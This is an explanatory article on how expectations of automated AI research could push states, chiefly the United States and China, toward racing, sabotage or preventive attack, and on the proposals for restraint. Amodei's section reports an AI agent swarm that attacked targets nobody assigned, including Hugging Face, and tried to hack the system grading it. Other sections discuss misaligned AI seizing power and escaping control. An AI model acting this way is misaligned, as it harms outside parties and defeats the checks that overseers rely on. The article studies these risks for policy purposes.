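# Race and preemption incentives among states approaching automated AI research

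## Why a coming shift in power can lead to war, and why AI research might cause one

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development with little or no human labour. No laboratory has fully achieved it, though the leading ones now hand a growing part of the work to their own models. The state that hosts the first laboratory to succeed might pull far ahead of its rivals in economic and military power, but it might also lose control of what the laboratory has built. Some scholars argue that this prospect endangers peace well before any laboratory succeeds, because a government that expects a rival to become much stronger has a reason to rush its own project, sabotage the rival's, or attack while it still can. Most of these scholars have the United States and China in mind.

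The argument uses a few terms from AI research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses a similar definition. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The main fear is that misalignment could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system.

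### How automated research could turn slow progress into fast progress

The pace of AI research currently depends heavily on people, who design experiments, write the code, and use the results to decide what to try next. Good researchers take many years to train, and no company can double its supply of them in a month. A model that could do the same job would lift that limit, because a company could run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night. If the copies found a way to build a better model, the company could use that model for research, and the next improvement would come sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the rapid progress it would produce an intelligence explosion.

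The loop could extend beyond software. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI could also improve the design and mass production of AI chips, and that each visible advance draws more investment into the field.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for rivals. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to build, and six generations separate today's systems from superintelligence. At a constant pace, reaching superintelligence takes six years. If each generation halves the time needed to build the next, the six take 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 months, or a little under two years in total. A rival that starts twelve months later, at the same pace, begins one generation behind. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the rival is still building its first generation. The lead has grown from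 one generation to more than five, even though neither side changed what it was doing.

Real research may not behave like this. Steps that AI cannot speed up limit how much faster a whole project can go. If writing code takes a quarter of a project's calendar time and AI cuts that to zero, the project runs only a third faster, because experiments still have to run and someone still has to choose among them. Ideas may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. There are further delays outside the laboratory. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who stress that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army.

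Experts lean towards expecting fast progress, though their views vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Forecast dates for the arrival of AGI have since become much earlier. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, in which AI systems fully take over their own improvement and only the supply of computing power limits the pace.

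### How far automation had come by the end of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget), up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic presented the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* as one of three numbers the public should be able to follow, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how a laboratory divides its compute.

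METR, an outside nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, then spent about eleven weeks with internal data and staff interviews to examine whether all this had made Anthropic faster. It concluded that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. It confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Its best guess was that AI itself had caused the speedup, and it found no shortage of compute or data about to slow progress.

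METR attached many caveats. The doubling may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, not for messier work. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent jump look bigger. METR's staff disagreed on some points, and they accepted that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon. Even so, METR's assessment deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, because METR saw data that outsiders do not see and takes no payment for its evaluations beyond free access to the models.

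In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind gave differing accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI had begun to automate some components of the work while people remained involved. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon marks both of the laboratory's warning thresholds for AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it, as not reached. On 29 November, after the laboratory had released four models in about five weeks, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its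 successors.

The two statements do not quite contradict each other. The October finding concerns the whole path from idea to finished model, and Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming that the loop runs on its own. AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. A laboratory in that position could have AI write most of its code and still save rather little time. The interview also came after three further releases, which the October report could not have taken into account. Still, depending on which statement they read, two foreign ministry analysts who each saw only one would form very different ideas of how close the United States was to automating AI research.

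Better data might settle some of this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing evidence consists of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much of the real work AI does or whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI*, which describes an expert workshop, that some observers take the growing use of AI inside companies as a sign that full automation is coming. Secrecy also makes the judgement harder. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Rival governments lack this evidence too, unless they have good intelligence. They have to act on what they believe, and the argument for war requires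 only that they believe a large shift in power is coming.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and a preemptive attack when it believes the rival is about to attack. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, with Egyptian troops massed in the Sinai, is the textbook case of preemption, although historians argue over how imminent the danger was. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no bomb and could not have built one for years.

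Writers on AI often say "preemptive" when they mean "preventive". Nearly all the attacks they worry about are preventive, because the target would be a data centre or its power supply, neither of which poses an imminent military threat. But the threat of a preventive attack can also prompt a preemptive one, because a state that expects an attack on its laboratories has a motive to hit the attacker's forces first.

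### Fearon's commitment problem

Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it aroused in Sparta, and analysts of international relations have treated uneven growth as a cause of war ever since. But uneven growth alone doesn't explain why the two sides fight instead of reaching a settlement. War kills people and destroys wealth, so some peaceful division of whatever is at stake should leave both sides better off than fighting.

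In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives private information as one reason states go to war. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each has reason to bluff. AI could make strength even harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, and that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win.

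His other main answer, the commitment problem, applies even when both sides know everything. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future power, so the declining state may not believe the promises it makes today. Courts and police enforce contracts within a country, but no authority enforces agreements between states. The declining state may have reason to fight now if it expects that its rival, once stronger, will demand better terms and that it will then be too weak to refuse, even if it doesn't think the rival plans to attack.

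### A worked example

The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. Two states contest a stake worth 1 now and 5 later. One is in decline because its rival is about to make a breakthrough. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.5 today, but only 0.1 after the breakthrough. The winner keeps everything, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens.

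Fighting now gives the declining state an even chance at the whole stake of 6, minus the cost:

0.5 × (1 + 5) − 0.1 = 2.9

Compare this with the best peace that the rival can credibly offer. The rival can hand over all of today's stake, worth 1, because it can do so at once. Its promises about tomorrow are another matter. After the breakthrough the declining state could get only 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 = 0.4 by fighting, so the rival will have no reason to leave it more than that, whatever it said earlier. Peace is therefore worth:

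1 + 0.4 = 1.4

The declining state expects more than twice as much from fighting as from letting the shift in power happen. Yet both states would do better with a deal to split the stake evenly, now and later, which would give each of them 3, compared with the 2.9 each expects from war. The rival would gladly sign such a deal today. But after its breakthrough it can keep 4.6 of the later stake instead of the 2.5 the deal allows, and the declining state can foresee this.

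Now let war cost each side 3, as it might between nuclear powers. Fighting is worth 3 − 3 = 0. The later offer drops to nothing as well, since the declining state could no longer gain by fighting for a share, but it still has the 1 that it receives today. Peace wins. The answer flips at a cost of 2:

| Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Value of the best credible peace | Better for the declining state |
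|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | War |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | War |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | No difference |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Peace |

The size of the shift matters as much as the cost. If the cost is again 0.1 but the breakthrough lowers the declining state's chances only to 0.45, the rival must leave it 0.45 × 5 − 0.1 = 2.15 later on. Peace is then worth 3.15, which is more than war is worth. The break-even point is a fall to 0.4. Ordinary economic growth moves the balance of power a little each year, so states have time to adjust the terms between them. An intelligence explosion might move it a long way between one round of talks and the next. This is the main reason to think AI could produce the kind of shift Fearon had in mind.

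Doubt about whether the breakthrough will happen has the same effect as a smaller shift in power. If the declining state gives the breakthrough only a one-in-four chance, its expected chance of winning a later war falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and fighting and waiting again have the same value, 2.9. The unsettled evidence on research automation therefore affects the risk of war. A government that reads Google DeepMind's October report has less reason to fight than one that reads METR's work.

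The example leaves out several complications. The winner of a real war would not keep everything, and some benefits of AI, such as new medicines, could spread to both sides without a war. A war could also range from a single strike on a data centre to a nuclear exchange, and a leader has to guess which will follow a first blow. The high figure of 3 depends on each side keeping a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could remove that capability by finding submarines or perfecting missile defences. Fearon doubts this and expects countermeasures to work even against superintelligence.

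AI might also weaken the commitment problem itself. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help countries make binding commitments or monitor arms control agreements. But a declining state has to choose before the breakthrough, so a tool that arrives with the breakthrough comes too late to reassure it. Beforehand, the rival can give up part of its future advantage in a way it cannot easily take back, for instance by sharing its technology or opening its data centres to inspectors. Unlike a promise alone, such measures raise the 0.1 in the example.

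### Haste, sabotage and attack

The argument predicts that states approaching automated AI research will face three pressures, one of which is to hurry. The rising state is most vulnerable just before its breakthrough, so it wants to get through that period quickly. The declining state can escape its decline by making the breakthrough itself. Both therefore have a motive to commit large amounts of money and chips, and to cut short the testing that might catch a misaligned system.

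Another is sabotage, meaning covert or deniable action, by cyber or physical means, that disrupts a rival's AI project. The table shows why it is attractive. A government that would never accept a loss of 3 from a war might readily accept a loss of 0.1 to corrupt a training run or disable a power transformer, provided that it can keep the conflict from escalating. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would create a deterrence regime in which states respond to any rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage. In this proposal, "intelligence recursion" means fully autonomous AI research and development, which could set off an intelligence explosion if it ran fast enough. Such deterrent threats depend on redlines, which are stated or understood thresholds that would bring a response if crossed.

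The gravest pressure is toward preventive attack, which could come from either side of the race. The laggard may attack to stop the leader, or the leader may attack to stop the laggard from catching up. Burdette and Demelash take the second case seriously, though they judge war unlikely overall. The United States faced that choice between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and knew that the Soviet Union was working on them. Bertrand Russell, among others, favoured threatening Moscow with war to make it accept international control of the bomb. The United States did not do so, and its monopoly ended. So a power shift on that scale can pass without a preventive war, although the Soviet bomb did not threaten to leave the United States helpless. Rendall and colleagues add that even mistaken fears of a first strike could make political leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

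### Where the idea came from

In *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that an intelligence explosion would intensify the competition between states, because the first state to reach one might gain so much. He also thought it gave states an unusual reason to cooperate, because a badly built system could ruin the winner along with everyone else.

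The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a far larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether one project could win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. He argued that the answer depends largely on how fast the final stretch of progress goes. Rivals can copy the front-runner and catch up if it takes decades, but the front-runner probably finishes alone if it takes days or weeks. Bostrom also described how the fear of being overtaken could lead competing projects to spend less on safety. Burdette and Demelash later linked the idea to scholarship on preventive war, citing Fearon's article, when they asked in 2025 whether the approach of AGI could tempt states to fight for its advantages or to deny them to a rival.

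## The case for winning the race, or denying victory to a rival

Some writers argue that if automated AI research will give one state a decisive strategic advantage, their own state should hurry to get it first. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins, which it describes as common among American policymakers and think tanks. Defenders of racing also argue that a large lead helps safety, because a state far ahead of its rivals can stop and test what it has built, which it probably couldn't do with a rival close behind. A more modest version of the case is only that the rival should not win.

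### The early case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known early form in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and found AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. Companies could then run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million automated researchers, which might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might prove as one-sided in war as the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when it destroyed about 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost about thirty.

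Aschenbrenner's argument about safety depends on the same lead. During an intelligence explosion, models would change so fast that methods that controlled one generation might fail on the next. A laboratory two years ahead could spend six months on that problem and still finish first, while one two months ahead would have to choose between working on it and staying ahead. He also wanted the United States to use its lead to offer China a share of the benefits in return for restraint. But he thought the laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could eliminate the lead by stealing them, and he expected the US government to take over the effort before long.

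In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar idea its leading recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. AI and cloud companies would receive multiyear government contracts, and the Pentagon would give the industry's supplies its highest priority rating.

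The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for an AGI programme. American scientists built the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get it first, but Germany had dropped any serious attempt in 1942. The Allies did not establish this until late 1944, and they continued the project even then. Since a government can race for years against a rival that has stopped competing, the case for an AGI programme needs evidence of what China is actually doing, as well as a reason to fear a Chinese victory.

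### Amodei's slower race

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also fears a Chinese victory, but he wants progress to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as this one, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

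He proposes that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. First, evaluators with access similar to an employee's would work inside each company, a step Anthropic accepted at once without waiting for others. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

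Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead the projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. As quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that the Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that if they escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In November, Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He denied that this meant rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he wants the US to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

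China may not accept that combination. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser doubts that China will negotiate with people who describe it as a grave danger. The adviser also cites research in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though that research did not cover political leaders.

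The larger difficulty is that the American lead may be too short. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. But in April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom Amodei cites on the danger from China, put the lead at only three to six months, as Curtis reported in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. If Bessent is right, the United States could gain at most six months by using up its whole lead. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China, the step Amodei is least sure of.

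Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead would allow. His group also modelled one of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve its successors. Even on generous assumptions, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard for an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, a last resort he shares with Amodei despite his sharp criticism of him.

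*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that even Amodei's modest slowdown gives too much away. The best reply is *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, in which Avi Parrack (2026) of the research organisation Forethought argues that people are measuring the wrong lead. The United States is a few months ahead in research, but it has about nine times China's AI computing power, an advantage Parrack measures in years.

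Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally good models. On these figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. An American laboratory that had used up its lead could therefore keep pace with the Chinese one on two-sevenths of its chips and put the rest into safety and security. The gap between the two countries is wider. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research, China has half a unit left to run AI workers in its economy and army, while the United States has 8.5 units, or 17 times as much.

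Parrack's case is persuasive, but it depends on export controls and on the laboratories keeping their secrets. China would erode the American advantage if it could buy or make enough chips. Parrack himself calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy algorithms, steal a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or train its own systems on the outputs of American ones, and he doubts that the laboratories are on course to keep out a determined state. Theft, which also worries Aschenbrenner, weakens the case for speed more than the case for pacing, because every American advance also helps China advance while the secrets leak. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* concludes that slowing American laboratories would therefore slow Chinese ones too.

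### From a better model to military power

All of these calculations depend on the assumption that a lead in AI is worth a great deal in war. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never explains how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination. A country can have the best model and still trail in robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI in its institutions. Drones need minerals, components, energy, factories and trained units. According to Bauschard, a lead matters when it lets one side do something specific to the other, at scale, that the other cannot counter, and when that advantage lasts beyond the release of the next model.

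His own example of a lead that would matter is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure through cyberspace while American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. The case for racing is strongest here because a cyber weapon is software, so a state could turn a better model into a better weapon in weeks without building a factory. Amodei's drones illustrate the danger less well because they have to be manufactured. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to transform robotics and industry too, which would eventually supply the factories, but a rival would see them being built and have time to respond.

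Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then treating it as a tool that would obey China. The accusation is only partly fair, because Amodei's sentence about China allows for both the Chinese projects losing control of AI and their keeping control and using the result against democracies. The criticism applies more strongly to anyone who assumes that the United States would stay in control of what it built in a hurry. An American victory is worth having only if Americans can still control the system that won it, which depends partly on how racing affects safety.

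### Kreps's case for a shorter period of uncertainty

Political scientist Sarah Kreps sees merit in speed, less to win the race than to shorten the long period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, she says she believes this period is the most dangerous because governments cannot tell what their rivals' systems can do, what the rivals intend or where their redlines lie.

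Kreps builds on the security dilemma, as the political scientist Robert Jervis described it in 1978. When one state arms to protect itself, another that cannot tell defence from offence assumes the worst and arms as well. Each may then think it safer to strike soon than to wait. She compares this to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other during crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Outsiders can count missiles, but progress in AI is harder to judge because it sits in datasets, private code and computing clusters. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal mistake.

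Kreps does not recommend speed alone. Her argument assumes that governments and competing companies can follow one another's progress through evidence such as benchmark results and the scale of training runs. Compute tracking, hardware audits and the energy use of data centres could provide more evidence without intrusive inspections. She also expects AGI to calm crises. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or where sanctions would do unintended harm. If rivals ran their separate systems under shared protocols, they might at least begin a crisis with similar forecasts.

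Openness is the hardest part to secure. Kreps concedes that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage. She hopes for small, verifiable steps. But a race makes each secret more valuable, even among companies in one country. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment are an example.

Kreps's advice also depends on her timetable, which put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, a long and dangerous wait. In the next chapter of the same collection, Brundage, who thinks the speed of the race is the danger, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to right, haste could shorten the uncertain period by only months, leaving only the second half of her advice, transparency.

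A deeper problem is that uncertainty sometimes prevents war. Kreps's argument addresses private information, the first of Fearon's causes of war, but not the commitment problem, which greater clarity can make worse. In the worked example above, doubt about the breakthrough was enough to remove the declining state's reason to fight. Openness would reassure a government that had overestimated its rival but alarm one that had underestimated it.

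### Denying the rival

A state that cannot win may still try to stop a rival from winning. The United States already practices a mild form of denial through export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 paper that America and its allies mainly needed to avoid squandering their advantage, which meant not making it easier for China to catch up. This kind of denial works slowly and suits a country that is ahead.

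*Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. If the United States were losing ground, it could go beyond export controls to harsher means of denying a rival victory, ranging from cyber sabotage to strikes on data centres.

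The worked example shows the appeal of denying victory to a rival if the United States takes the place of the declining state. The United States does not have to reach superintelligence itself, only to keep its chances in a later war from collapsing. Delaying the rival helps if the United States can use the time to catch up or strengthen its defences. If it cannot, it has to attack again, against a target that is by then better guarded.

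Cyber sabotage and missile strikes, the two ends of the range, carry very different risks. An attacker can deny cyber sabotage, and the victim may not even be sure that an attack took place. The editors of Kreps and colleagues point out that covert attacks weaken deterrence, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify. Sabotage is therefore less risky to try, but a victim might also blame an ordinary failure on its rival and retaliate without cause. A missile strike on a data centre in China would leave no such doubt. It would be an open attack on the territory of a nuclear power, whose leaders would have to judge within hours whether the attacker would go on to hit other targets.

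The most direct objection is that Beijing can follow the same reasoning, and Bessent estimates that China is currently behind. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were nearing AGI, they could move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. Aschenbrenner wanted a large lead as a margin for safety, but Chinese leaders would see it as a sign that they had little time left to act. If a state that falls behind may bomb its rival's data centres, a large American lead would give China a reason to bomb American ones.

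## The case that racing defeats its own purpose and states should agree to stop

If a large lead gives the rival a reason to attack, winning the race may be less safe than it looks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their case in *The Manhattan Trap* on this point. They accept the assumptions that motivate racing and try to show that those same assumptions make a race self-defeating. They do not argue that superintelligence is near or that people would probably lose control of it. A racer who rejects their conclusion therefore has to give up one of the assumptions behind racing or find a gap in the reasoning.

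### Two assumptions and where they lead

The first assumption is that superintelligence gives the state that builds it a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman say this requires military capability to jump too fast for rivals to keep up, and the new system to be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The second assumption is that states understand this and put their own survival first, so they race out of fear rather than ambition.

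On these assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. Its leaders might decide that letting the project finish was more dangerous than a limited attack with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, since Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war. In one war game about an AI race, states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

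The United States could escape this danger if China failed to grasp what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. It could try to hide its own project, but power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. China might also hold back from attacking because it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be too close for the Americans to spend extra months on safety, which was their reason for wanting a lead. If China can steal the models, American research helps it keep up. Security extreme enough to prevent theft would give China more reason to attack, and would probably concentrate the project in a few places, where a single strike could do more damage.

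Even if nobody attacks, the state that wins the race could lose control of its AI system. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers could also overpower its owner, so losing control of it would be a disaster for the winner too. The system would also have to be far more capable than every rival AI system at the time, which suggests that progress just before that point would be very rapid and leave little time to invent new controls. If winning would bring this much military power, then loss of control would be both worse and more likely.

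Even an obedient superintelligence could ruin what the race was meant to protect. The company, official or agency that commanded it would have the same advantage over other Americans as the United States had over China, which would make a coup far easier. Katzke and Futerman think such a system would need principles that override its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles takes time and public debate, which aren't possible in a secret race.

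Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which both states would prefer mutual restraint and each would race only if it expected the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would gain by racing whatever the other did. In one of their examples, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it, and sees a 20% chance that China will build it if America holds back. A government that cares only about survival would build, because building carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20% risk. Inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse the decision. The decision would also reverse if the possibility of war or a coup added more than ten percentage points to the risk of the American project. Verification can therefore work even if it is far from perfect. They even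 doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement, because the fear of war might be enough.

### What happens when an assumption fails

Many people reject the first assumption. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would not free any state from its vulnerability to nuclear attack, partly because nobody could test a disarming strike in advance and partly because the defender could use decoys or smuggle bombs into cities. If he is right and governments know it, they have no dominance to race for and much less reason to attack. This objection does little to weaken the case against racing, because it also removes the main motive to race.

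The argument against racing is harder to make when the expected advantage is large but not decisive. The worked example above showed that a small enough shift in power gives the declining state no reason to attack, so a government that expects a shift of this size can want to race without expecting to provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman expect the gains from gradual progress to spread across borders, and rivals to notice and interfere if one state starts to pull away for good. That is a reasonable answer to a government that hopes to reach dominance gradually, but not to one that would settle for less. For the second government, the case for restraint has to rest mainly on the danger of losing control of AI.

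Weakening the second assumption hurts the argument more. A state that wants to dominate others has a reason to build superintelligence even if its rival stops, and a treaty with such a state needs the enforcement that Katzke and Futerman think unnecessary. Leaders must also believe in the dangers of superintelligence before they will want restraint, whereas believing in its military value is enough to make them want a race. A government that was sure superintelligence would win wars, and equally sure that its engineers could control it, might race even if it cared only about survival. The domestic danger also differs between the two sides. Chinese leaders have no liberal democracy to lose, though the Communist Party might well fear a project director with more power than the Politburo.

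The argument is strong against Aschenbrenner, who expects a decisive advantage and thinks Beijing will come to expect it too. It is weaker as a prediction that governments will recognize that racing is self-defeating and stop.

### Dangers that alignment would not remove

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add dangers that depend less on one decisive moment. They describe five possible catastrophes, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. A misaligned AGI might seize power, or a small group might use an obedient one to do so. Fear of a rival's AGI might start a preventive war. A series of disruptions might weaken society until it collapsed. People might also hand over one decision after another to AI, each for good competitive reasons, until they no longer controlled their own institutions.

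Solving alignment directly removes only the first of these. If each catastrophe had, for illustration, an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%, and perfect alignment would lower it only to about 19%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim only that the five rest on substantially different assumptions, not that they are independent. They note that reducing some of the risks may increase others, since an AGI that obeys its owners is also easier to misuse.

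Racing leaves safety researchers less time to learn from each generation of models. If it doubles the speed of development, they have half as long before the next generation replaces it. Racers often reply that researchers need powerful models to study, so slower progress would delay safety research along with the danger. But much of that research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, and a laboratory gains little from a test if competition keeps it from stopping when a model fails. Better models also don't make a legislature deliberate faster or settle what the loser of a race would accept in place of war.

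Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that a state that races can provoke the very rival it hopes to beat. Writing in July 2025, they saw no race to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. That description is now dated, since by April 2026 the American Treasury Secretary was describing his country's lead over China in months. The warning still applies because a government that announces a race makes it harder for its rival to believe in restraint.

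They take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They say no rival is that certain to race, and that a state's own conduct affects what the other side does. This is reasonable, but defence planners prepare for a rival who can't be persuaded, and the argument doesn't cover that case. Unlike Katzke and Futerman, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an agreement would need very strong enforcement, and they find few concrete proposals for it.

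### Brundage's rules and penalties

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI development continue under common standards that Washington and Beijing could both want. Neither gains if the other loses control of its AI, so both could agree to keep people in charge of it. Both could accept a minimum level of security against theft for, say, the five to ten most capable projects. They could also agree to stop widely available models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. One possible test is whether getting a dangerous ability out of a model costs more than creating that ability by other means.

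To check compliance, Brundage would start with chips, because few companies can make the best ones and large clusters are hard to hide. Since a chip can perform only so many calculations a second, inspectors who know how many chips a country has can work out the most computing it could have done and ask it to account for the total. The aim would be to shrink the unexplained part, which he calls "dark compute", to an acceptable size. He concedes that inspectors probably couldn't tell from outside a data centre whether the work inside is civilian or military, or permitted or forbidden, so they would also need checks on the software and hardware. He thinks this could work for the most advanced systems but not for the thousands of smaller ones.

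The penalties would rise in steps with clear triggers. A state that broke the rules could lose access to new chips or have existing ones switched off remotely, and then face tariffs, visa bans or a full embargo. A coalition could threaten force in extreme cases, such as when a state removes human oversight from AI systems doing high-risk research, which would cover some forms of fully automated AI research. States that complied would get rewards such as early access to commercial products.

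### A treaty against superintelligence

The most developed treaty text would stop much more. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that misaligned AI could cause human extinction. They want a treaty because they think an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

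Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The last column of the table shows how long a run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster an owner could keep outside monitored facilities.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
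| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site | A week to two years |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses judged safe | More than two years |

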